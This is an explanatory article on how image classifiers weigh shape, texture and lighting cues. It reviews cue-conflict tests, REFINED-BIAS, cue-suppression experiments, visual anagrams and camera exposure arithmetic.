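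4. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits how long the brain can go on processing the picture. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them to choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer.
5. The four CNNs classified the same images. The researchers converted each of the ImageNet classes to one of the 16 categories where they could, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

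For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. If n_s is the number of shape answers and n_t the number of texture answers, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The calculation excludes any other answer, such as "dog". A classifier with a shape bias of 50% gives the shape answer and the texture answer equally often.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The three older CNNs scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet), so all four CNNs classified images by texture more often than by shape. A larger CNN trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar bias to its ImageNet counterpart.

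### Stylized-ImageNet and BagNets

CNNs' bias toward texture could come from their design or from the images they are trained on. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph is redrawn in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This mostly preserves the object's outline but replaces its surface texture with brushwork unrelated to its class. They made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet would not have been trained on the technique used in the test.

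A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. The network's design had not changed, so the training images must account for most of the difference.

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, help explain why ordinary ImageNet training leads classifiers to rely on texture. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that examines small patches of the image separately. It classifies the image by which local features occur, regardless of their position, so it can't put together the outline of a whole cat. Geirhos and colleagues compared three BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on both datasets. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the model's five highest-ranked answers.

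| Model | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. On ImageNet, a network limited to such patches scores less than seven points below the ordinary ResNet-50, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole outlines. On Stylized-ImageNet, the same restriction lowers accuracy by 30 points.

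The BagNets show that local information is nearly sufficient for ImageNet, but an ordinary ResNet-50 can take in the whole picture and may also use information that isn't local. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels can contain an eye or part of a wheel, so local information includes small shapes as well as texture, an ambiguity that also matters for the cue-conflict test.

The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone labelled only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with its first answer, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues recovered the loss by training on both datasets together and then again on ImageNet, which gave 76.7%, and they presented the gain as a benefit of shape-based recognition. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, later ran the cue-conflict test on that network and measured a shape bias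 of only 22.9%, compared with 22.2% for the standard one. The last round of ordinary training had apparently removed nearly all of the preference for shape, so the network's slightly higher accuracy did not come from a strong shape bias at the time of testing.

### What training and prompts can change

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for milder ways to change what a network learns than repainting a million photographs. They first trained new CNNs on images whose shape and texture conflicted, teaching some networks to name the shape and others the texture. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, so CNNs are evidently capable of learning it.

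One cause of the texture bias was training on random crops. Developers usually do this to get more variety out of each photograph, and the crops can be as small as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a cat is likely to contain fur but not the cat's outline. Training on a central crop of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Hermann and colleagues then altered the training photographs in ways that everyday seeing might, by distorting colours and adding blur and noise. The changes in this table are cumulative:

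| ResNet-50 training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger alterations, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

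The last network classifies by shape more often than by texture, even though it was not trained on any stylised pictures. It is also 5.5 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, so a developer who wants a higher shape bias may have to accept lower accuracy.

Changing the training objective or the architecture made less difference. For example, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and replacing its convolutions with attention, the operation that vision transformers use to relate parts of an image, lowered this to 20.2%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the shape class from the activity in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, and it was correct for 66.2% of the cue-conflict images. Information about shape was therefore present late in the network, but the network made little use of it in its own answers.

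Users of vision-language models can also influence the preference by asking the model to rely on one cue. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave models from 2023 and early 2024 the cue-conflict images with a list of the 16 categories and asked which option best described the image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most models scored higher than the CLIP-type model that many of them use to process images, which scored about 60%.

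These models rarely gave substantial probability to both the shape class and the texture class. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an open model, those two classes were the two most likely answers for only 17.7% of the images. Usually the class matching one cue received nearly all the probability, and the second most likely answer was an unrelated class.

Telling the models to identify the shape changed little, because a neutral question already produced mostly shape answers. Telling them to identify the texture had a larger effect. Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model write and revise prompts automatically, using the shape bias as feedback. Prompts moved the shape bias to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the answers matched either the shape or the texture. The search for prompts used the same images as the reported result, so the range might be narrower on new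 images, but a better search might find stronger prompts.

People are not much easier to redirect than vision-language models. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other participants to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, and their shape bias fell only to about 70%. Changing the prompt can shift a vision-language model's shape bias by 23 points, which is as large as many differences between models, so a reported shape bias is hard to interpret without the prompt.

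### Objections to the images and icons

All the figures so far depend on one set of 1,280 images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the design of these images pushes CNNs towards texture answers, and that the experiment's design pushes people towards shape answers.

Their most basic complaint is that style transfer carries over colour and small pieces of shape along with texture. In one test image, a boat has the texture of chairs, which includes recognisable parts of chairs, so a CNN that answers "chair" may be responding to a chair leg. Geirhos and colleagues accepted some of this in their definition of texture, which includes a crowd of bottles even though each bottle has a shape. But the overlap weakens the conclusion, because the experiment separates the outline of the whole object from everything else, including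 local shape.

Kim and colleagues found statistical signs of the same leak. For each class, they compared how accurately models recognised the texture in cue-conflict images with how accurately they recognised silhouettes and edges, which contain only shape. The two accuracies were correlated, which would not be expected if the textures contained no shape.

Style transfer also repaints the white background along with the object, so an airplane with clock texture is surrounded by more clock texture. A CNN combines evidence from every position in the image, so the repainted background gives the texture class more chances to influence the answer. In one of the original control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the CNNs' texture bias was less pronounced. They warned that these images are harder to interpret because the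 boundary between texture and shape is less clear. Even so, the result is what one would expect if the repainted background had inflated the original measurements of texture bias.

The objection to the human results is that participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Someone who had seen a confusing picture for a fifth of a second could match its outline to the most similar icon, but no icon showed a texture such as fur or elephant skin. The icons might therefore have raised the human score, but they can't explain ResNet-50's score, because the icons were not part of the CNNs' input.

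Kim and colleagues add that many of the images are hard to read. They asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of cue-conflict images, and the answers were right for 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. Style transfer has no setting that fixes how much of each cue appears in the image, so the balance varies. In one image, a bear disappears almost entirely under clock texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and CNNs.

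This matters for the human score, since people can't choose a texture they don't recognise. Suppose a person recognises the shape in 78% of the images and the texture in 42%, independently of each other, and picks one at random when they recognise both. They would give shape answers for about 62% of the images and texture answers for about 26%, which is a shape bias of 71% without any preference for shape. The calculation is rough, partly because the 22 people took a web survey instead of the original laboratory test. It suggests that unreadable textures account for a good part of the human score, although 95.9% is still far above 71%.

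### What the score leaves out

Even with perfect images, the shape bias would not show how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture, because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a shape bias of 80%. One identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%, while the other identifies them in 80% and 20%. The first model fails on 90% of the images, so its few successes are weak evidence for any claim about how it classifies images.

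A rising shape bias therefore doesn't have to mean better recognition of shape. In the results of Hermann and colleagues, the share of shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, but the fall in texture answers also raised the shape bias. If texture answers had fallen to 23.3% and shape answers had stayed at 11.7%, the shape bias would still have risen from 19.5% to 33.4%. Reporting both shares beside the ratio, as Hermann and colleagues did, avoids this confusion.

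The ratio also excludes refusals. In the tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, GPT-4V refused to answer for 131 of the 1,280 images, and these are not counted in its shape bias.

The list of permitted answers also affects the result. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test counts only those that belong to the 16 categories. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first for an image and "cat" second. Rabbits are not among the 16 categories, so the test records "cat" as the network's answer. If the image has the shape of a cat, this is scored as recognising the shape, even though the network would have answered "rabbit" in normal use.

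Kim and colleagues measured the effect on a group of CNNs trained on ImageNet. With the restricted list, the answers matched the shape in 20% of cases on average and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 classes available, as in normal use, they matched the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters matched neither. For ResNet-50, the ratio changed less, from 22% with the restricted list to a little under 20% without it. The restriction therefore makes CNNs look much better at classifying these images than they are, but it doesn't cause ResNet-50's apparent preference for texture.

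### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue by itself. It has 20 classes with 300 images each. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, by texture.

To make a shape image, a program isolates the object in a photograph, blurs its interior to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them so that no larger structure remains. People then check the results and remove bad images.

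The new cues are much easier for people to recognise. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much a group of raters agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Cue-conflict images | REFINED-BIAS images |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes that people named correctly | 78% | 99% |
| Textures that people named correctly | 42% | 87% |
| Agreement on shape (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
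| Agreement on texture (kappa) | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The scoring is new as well. Ordinary accuracy treats a model that ranks the right class second in the same way as one that ranks it hundredth. Kim and colleagues use the reciprocal rank instead, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. If r_i is the rank of the right class for image i among all the classes, and there are N images of a given cue, then

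sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

For example, a model that ranks the right class first on one image, second on another and fourth on a third has a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Each model gets a sensitivity score for shape, S, and another for texture, T. Its texture preference is T/(S + T).

A standard ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568. Kim and colleagues report its texture preference as 0.49 (the two sensitivities above give 0.50), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. By this measure, the best-known example of a texture-biased network has almost no bias.

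The BagNet results are good evidence that the two sensitivities measure what they should. The BagNet with 9 × 9-pixel patches, which are too small to show an object's outline, scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. Shape sensitivity rises to 0.24 with larger patches.

The separate scores also show a case where the old ratio would be misleading. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes calculated to cause errors. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, more than three times the standard network's. On REFINED-BIAS, it was less sensitive than the standard network to both texture and shape, with a shape sensitivity of 0.43 compared with 0.56. Despite its higher shape bias, it had not become better at recognising white-on-black outlines.

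Another part of the validation is less convincing. Kim and colleagues took 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained with different methods and stated in advance which methods should raise the preference for shape. The REFINED-BIAS results matched their expectations in every case, while the cue-conflict results did not. For instance, they expected adversarial training to favour neither cue. If that expectation is wrong, the cue-conflict test could be right about adversarial training, and the match would count against REFINED-BIAS.

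The shape images are white lines on black, so they also look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, the same problem that led to cue-conflict images. On average, CNNs ranked the right class first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. These scores don't show how many of the failures on shape come from the unfamiliar style.

### Does REFINED-BIAS measure a preference?

The cue-conflict test shows a classifier a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and checks which animal it names. REFINED-BIAS tests the two cues separately. It measures shape recognition on clocks and hourglasses and texture recognition on strawberries and coral, then divides one score by the sum of the two. A classifier could recognise an hourglass's outline and a strawberry's skin equally well and still answer "strawberry" every time it saw an hourglass covered in strawberry skin.

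People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in REFINED-BIAS. From those accuracies, the new preference formula gives a shape preference of 0.53, which is almost neutral. Yet on the cue-conflict images people chose shape 95.9% of the time, while a hypothetical person with no preference would have chosen it 71% of the time. Either people hardly prefer shape, which contradicts much research on human vision, or the formula measures something other than preference.

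Newer training recipes show the same pattern. One ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe scored 0.83 for shape and 0.67 for texture on REFINED-BIAS, both clearly better than the standard network. On the cue-conflict images, its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's 22.2%. Evidently, a network can become much better at recognising outlines alone without classifying by outline more often when the texture conflicts with it.

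The choice of classes also affects the result. When Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with classes that have less distinctive shapes and textures, none of the four kinds of training that should favour shape had a statistically significant effect on the preference, while adversarial training now did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes, which seems reasonable. But it is hard to treat the ratio as a property of the network when it depends on which shapes and textures the tester picked. With slightly harder shape classes, for example, ResNet-50's texture preference would have come out above 0.5.

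Kim and colleagues respond to a similar doubt by arguing that their measure does capture preference, and more precisely than the older test, because it doesn't count a failure to recognise one cue as a preference for the other. They are right that the older test has this flaw. Still, the two sensitivities are more informative than the preference calculated from them, because they show which kinds of information a network can use when nothing else is available and allow fair comparisons between networks on the same cue.

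Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between favoring a cue when cues conflict and relying on it in ordinary pictures. A network might follow texture in most conflicts because it is the more conspicuous cue, even if the network would do nearly as well without it. When they weakened one cue at a time instead of making two compete, CNNs depended most on local shape. This fits the suspicion that some "texture" answers in the older test were responses to small pieces of objects.

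A fair test of preference needs images in which texture and shape conflict but are both recognisable. A tester could start with outlines and surfaces that the classifier already recognises separately, combine them so that the surface appears only inside the outline, and keep only the images in which people can name both. Geirhos and colleagues chose source pictures that their classifiers already recognised, but they did not remove the images in which style transfer had made one of the cues unrecognisable.

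## How much accuracy is lost when texture is removed?

Burgert and colleagues used suppression tests to measure how much a classifier depends on each cue. These tests weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and leave the others as intact as possible. A large drop in accuracy means the classifier needed that cue. If accuracy barely changes, either the classifier did not use the cue or the other cues were enough without it.

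### How the tests weaken each cue

To remove texture, Burgert and colleagues applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, giving more weight to those that are close by and similar in colour. In a photo of a cat against a pale wall, the filter blends neighbouring hairs together because their colours are similar, but it leaves the cat's outline fairly sharp because the cat and the wall have very different colours.

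The researchers disrupted shape by cutting the picture into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid gives nine tiles about 75 pixels wide, often large enough to hold a cat's whole head. Shuffling these breaks up the arrangement of the whole animal, which the researchers call global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives 36 tiles about 37 pixels wide, and the cuts also run through ears and paws, disrupting what they call local shape. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

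The result of each test is a relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy on the changed images / accuracy on the originals

For example, a ResNet-50 with standard training labelled 95.4% of the original photographs correctly. Its relative accuracy on the small tiles was 27.6%, so it labelled about 26% of those images correctly. Dividing by accuracy on the original photographs allows comparisons between classifiers that start from different levels.

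### People and classifiers on the same images

The test used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories such as airplane, knife and oven. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, either in its original form or with one of the four changes, so nobody could recognise a changed photograph from having seen the original. Each picture appeared as briefly as in the cue-conflict experiment, but people answered by clicking on a written category name or "not clear" instead of a silhouette icon.

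The table gives accuracy on the originals and relative accuracy for each change.

| | Originals | Texture weakened | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN), standard training | 95.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN), modern training | 93.1% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
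| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 85.6% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 92.9% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 73.0% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT (CLIP-type) | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy with the texture filter and nearly three quarters with the small tiles. People also found the small tiles hardest, but they lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mostly on local shape.

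The second ResNet-50 has the same design but was trained for longer, on more heavily altered photographs. It kept 62% of its accuracy on the small tiles, compared with 28% for the first, so the weakness doesn't come from the design alone. But modern training doesn't always remove it. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other CNNs with elaborate training recipes, kept only 24% and 22%.

Transformers had no clear advantage as a group, since ViT did about as well as the modern ResNet-50. DeiT did better than both, but the transformers in the table have about 87 million weights each and ResNet-50 has 26 million, so size could explain some of DeiT's lead over ResNet-50. The CLIP-type model came closest to people on every change except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions may be the reason. It's hard to tell whether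 captions helped, because this model also trained on 400 million pictures, and DeiT, which trained on ImageNet alone, was less than three points behind it on the small tiles.

The gap between people and models also depends on the scoring. A model's answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas a person who was 40% sure of "dog" could still click on it. Burgert and colleagues rescored three of the models by taking the most probable category as the answer. ConvNeXtV2's relative accuracy on the small tiles rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, within two points of the human score. The standard ResNet-50's rose only to 36.1%. The ranking of the four changes by harm stayed the same for all three models.

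### Unequal doses

The conclusion about texture depends on how much texture the filter removed. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 ImageNet images. Their texture score averages the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. Their shape score averages two measures of how closely the edges in the changed image match those in the original. An unchanged image scores 1 on both.

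| Change | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling, 6 × 6 tiles | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The ResNet-50's relative accuracy of 79.5% is therefore for images with weakened texture, and it might lose far more accuracy if the rest of the texture were removed.

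The choice of grid matters just as much. Across these results and a control experiment on other grids, the standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy with 2 × 2 tiles, 83% with 3 × 3, 55% with 4 × 4, 28% with 6 × 6 and 7% with 8 × 8. It kept 80% when texture was removed, which falls between the results for the 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids. A tester who had used only the 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids would have found that texture mattered more than shape.

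A rough correction is to divide each loss in accuracy by the share of the cue that was removed. The filter removed 0.48 of the texture score and lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, or 43 points per unit. The small tiles removed 0.82 of the shape score and lowered accuracy by 72.4 points, or 88 points per unit. After this correction, local shape would still matter about twice as much as texture, although the raw losses differ by a factor of three and a half. The correction assumes that accuracy falls linearly as a cue is removed and that the units of the two scores are comparable, and neither assumption is safe. The filter also removed a fifth of the shape score, so some of its effect on accuracy may be due to damaged edges.

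None of the filters that Burgert and colleagues compared removes most of the texture and leaves the shape intact. Box blur, a stronger filter, lowers the texture score to 0.19, which nearly matches the shuffling, but it also removes almost two thirds of the shape score.

Shuffling also has the side effect of creating a grid of sharp seams that no ordinary photograph contains. To control for this, the researchers laid the seams from a shuffled image over the intact one.

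| Model | 4 × 4 seams only | 4 × 4 shuffled | 8 × 8 seams only | 8 × 8 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

The researchers conclude that the seams alone do not explain the losses, and the table supports this. But on the 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone account for 46 of the 93 points that the standard ResNet-50 lost to shuffling. Some of those 46 points may reflect damage to shape, since the seams also interrupt the object's edges. The seams account for only 9 of the 65 points ConvNeXtV2 lost, so its dependence on local shape is better established than ResNet-50's.

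Burgert and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that cues overlap, that no transformation removes a cue completely, that transformations may add artefacts, and that some training methods resemble the tests. For instance, the modern ResNet-50 was trained partly on pictures with a rectangle pasted in from another photograph, so it had some practice at recognising objects from fragments.

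### The choice of images

The researchers mostly chose the 50 photographs in each category that a pretrained ResNet-50 labelled most confidently, but there were too few for airplanes, knives and ovens, so they added some by hand. A network is likely to be most confident when several cues strongly indicate the same class, and losing any one of them then does less harm. The selection therefore probably makes every cue look less necessary than it would be in an average photograph. It also favours the standard ResNet-50, which scored higher on the originals than any other model they tested, including several that are more accurate on ImageNet as a whole.

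Burgert and colleagues also ran a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and calculated the relative accuracy for each class. The average was 62% with the texture filter and 24% with the small tiles. The loss from the filter was nearly twice as large as with 16 categories, rising from about 20% to 38%, while the loss from the tiles hardly changed. The selection of confident images may be one cause. Another is that the full set has much finer classes. With 16 categories, any breed of dog counts as "dog", but ImageNet requires the right breed, and the coat often distinguishes one breed from another. The Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes that depended most on texture.

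Shuffling still did more harm than the filter in 88% of the classes. The exceptions make sense, since the classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall. However, the rough correction for dose now gives 79 points per unit of texture and 92 per unit of local shape, which are nearly equal. These experiments are good evidence that a standard ResNet-50 doesn't recognise objects by texture alone, but weak evidence that texture matters much less to it than local shape.

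### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on fifteen image collections, five each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. The collections have different numbers of classes, so a classifier that had lost all useful information would still score higher on some than on others by guessing. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the accuracy of random guessing:

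relative accuracy = (A_changed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

For example, if accuracy on a two-class task falls from 90% to 50%, the relative accuracy is 0, because guessing would also achieve 50%. The simpler ratio, 50/90, would give 56%.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy by far the most, while the texture filter and greyscale had little effect. On satellite images, the texture filter caused large losses in all five collections, perhaps because many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are themselves patterns. Greyscale also caused notable losses, and shuffling reduced accuracy less than it did on everyday photographs.

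The medical collections varied more. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of them, though not on ChestMNIST, whose images are already grey. The texture filter had a moderate effect on PathMNIST and BloodMNIST and little effect on RetinaMNIST or DermaMNIST. The RetinaMNIST result is hard to interpret because that classifier averaged only 44% across the classes on the original images.

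Some of the difference between domains comes from how the networks were trained. In the main results, the networks for the smaller everyday photograph collections were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. When trained from scratch, these everyday networks were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. Pretraining the satellite networks on ImageNet reduced the losses from weakened texture or colour by up to 20% and increased the losses from shuffling by up to 7%. The broad differences between domains remained, so results from everyday photographs are a poor guide to how much a satellite classifier relies on texture.

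### Visual anagrams

A shuffled photograph no longer looks like any object, so a classifier may fail on it just because such pictures are unfamiliar. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, avoid this problem by using sixteen square tiles that form a recognisable object in either of two arrangements. One set makes a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Both pictures contain the same colours, brushwork and small contours, and differ only in how the tiles are arranged.

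A text-to-image diffusion model generates the pairs. At each step, it estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the tiles in their original order and the word "wolf" in the prompt, and once with the tiles rearranged and the word "elephant". A program moves the tiles of the elephant estimate back to their original places, adds the two estimates and uses the sum to remove some of the noise. After many steps, the picture shows a wolf, and rearranging its tiles produces an elephant.

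The classifier chooses from nine categories. Its Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which it labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that considered only the contents of the tiles would give both pictures the same label, so it could never get a pair right.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs had an accuracy of 76.4% on ImageNet and a Configural Shape Score of 23.6%. SigLIP, a CLIP-type vision transformer of the same size, had a similar ImageNet accuracy of 75.0% but a Configural Shape Score of 77.8%. One version of DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels, scored 61.1%, and the best models' scores were close to people's. BagNets, the CNNs that can examine only small patches, scored near chance, which suggests that the borders of the tiles don't reveal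 the answer.

An experiment on DINOv2 supports the idea that the model combines information from distant parts of the picture. Doshi and colleagues limited which other patches each patch could draw on, one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could use only those within one or two steps, most of all when the limit was in the middle layers, but it hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones.

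The difference between the two transformers is large, but the scoring rule makes it look larger. If a model's errors on the two pictures in a pair were independent, 49% accuracy on single pictures would give a score of 24%, and 88% would give 78%. The style may also favour some models. The prompts asked for paintings in black on a grey background, and SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, has probably seen more paintings than a model trained on ImageNet.

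In the experiments of Burgert and colleagues, ViT and the CLIP-type model both kept more than 90% of their accuracy when the nine large tiles were shuffled, so neither needed the overall arrangement to recognise ordinary photographs. Models of these two kinds do differ greatly on the anagrams, which test whether a model can use the arrangement when nothing else will help.

The anagram results add to the doubts about shape bias as a measure of shape recognition. Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across the models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

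### Does less reliance on texture make a classifier more robust?

A robust classifier stays accurate when images change in ways its training did not cover. A classifier that relies less on texture might be more robust, because noise, blur and snow obscure the texture of a cat's fur before they hide its outline. Geirhos and colleagues, who had trained networks on stylised pictures to increase their shape bias, argued in 2018 that this increase improves robustness.

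Stylised training makes texture useless for telling classes apart and also shows the network far more varied pictures. Either change could make the network more robust. Burgert and colleagues cite Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, as evidence that stylised pictures may improve robustness independently of shape bias. They also cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, for the finding that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model performs on new kinds of images. If both papers are right, choosing a classifier for its high shape bias is not a reliable way to get a robust one.

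The suppression results also suggest that some models cope better with damaged pictures, whatever the damage. Across the twelve models that Burgert and colleagues tested, those that lost less accuracy to the texture filter also tended to lose less to the shuffling. The correlation between relative accuracy with weakened texture and relative accuracy on the small tiles, calculated from their results, is about 0.78. If classifiers differed mainly in which cue they preferred, it should have been negative. There are exceptions, such as EfficientNet, which lost less to the texture filter than the modern ResNet-50 did but far more to the small tiles.

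The ability to recognise whole shapes may predict robustness better than shape bias does. Doshi and colleagues report that models with higher Configural Shape Scores tend to be more robust to noise and to rely more on the object than on its background. But the highest-scoring models were also trained differently from ordinary ImageNet classifiers, often on far more pictures, and this could have improved both their shape recognition and their robustness. To test whether shape recognition itself makes models more robust, researchers would need to train copies of one network on the same photographs, improve the use of whole shapes in only some of the copies, and compare how well they all cope with noise.

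## How do lighting and exposure change predictions?

A tester can vary several lighting conditions separately, but most published evidence concerns only one, the overall brightness of the image.

### Light, shadow and exposure

Leaving shiny highlights aside, the light that a camera receives from a point on a surface is the product of two quantities:

light from the point = illumination at the point × reflectance of the point

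Reflectance is the share of the incoming light that the surface sends back, and it belongs to the object. Illumination comes from the surroundings.

Dimming a lamp multiplies the illumination by the same factor everywhere, so if a mug's white glaze reflected five times as much light as its blue stripe before, it still does. Changing the lamp's colour multiplies red, green and blue light by different factors, so a white mug looks orange by candlelight unless the camera corrects for it. Moving the lamp changes the illumination by a different factor at every point. The side of the mug now facing the lamp brightens, the other side darkens, and the shadow on the table moves. The border of a shadow can be as sharp as the outline of the mug, so moving the lamp can also add edges to the picture that don't belong to any object.

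Exposure depends on the camera as well as the lamp. The f-number N is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening, so a larger N means a smaller opening, and the amount of light let in is proportional to 1/N². The shutter stays open for t seconds. Photographers combine the two settings in the exposure value:

EV = log₂(N²/t)

Raising EV by one halves the light. At f/8 and 1/125 of a second, N²/t is 64 × 125 = 8,000, which gives an EV of 12.97. At f/5.6 and 1/250 of a second, it is 31.36 × 250 = 7,840, which gives 12.94. The two exposures differ by 0.03 stops, too little for anyone to see. The pictures can still differ because the wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus and the shorter exposure time leaves less motion blur.

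The ISO setting controls how much the camera amplifies the signal from the sensor. Raising it brightens the picture without adding any light, but it also amplifies the noise. Two photographs of the same mug can therefore be equally bright overall although one is much grainier.

### What a brightness slider does

Most image files store brightness on the sRGB scale, which runs from 0 to 255 and isn't proportional to light. For all but the darkest values, a stored value v corresponds to a relative amount of light

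L = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

A stored value of 200 gives L ≈ 0.578. Half of that is 0.289, which converts back to a stored value of about 146. A slider that halves the stored value gives 100 instead, which corresponds to 22% of the original light, more than two stops darker. The table compares three simple edits with a true halving of the light.

| Original value | Half the light | Value halved | Value multiplied by 0.73 | 54 subtracted |
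|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 146 | 100 | 146 | 146 |
| 100 | 71 | 50 | 73 | 46 |
| 50 | 34 | 25 | 37 | 0 |

Multiplying pixel values by 0.73 comes close to a real one-stop reduction in exposure at all three levels. Subtracting 54 is right for the bright pixel but turns the dark one black. Editing programs differ in which of these operations their brightness slider performs, so "brightness −50%" doesn't specify how much the light changed. Converting the pixel values to amounts of light, scaling those and converting back is more accurate, but still approximate because cameras also apply their own contrast curves.

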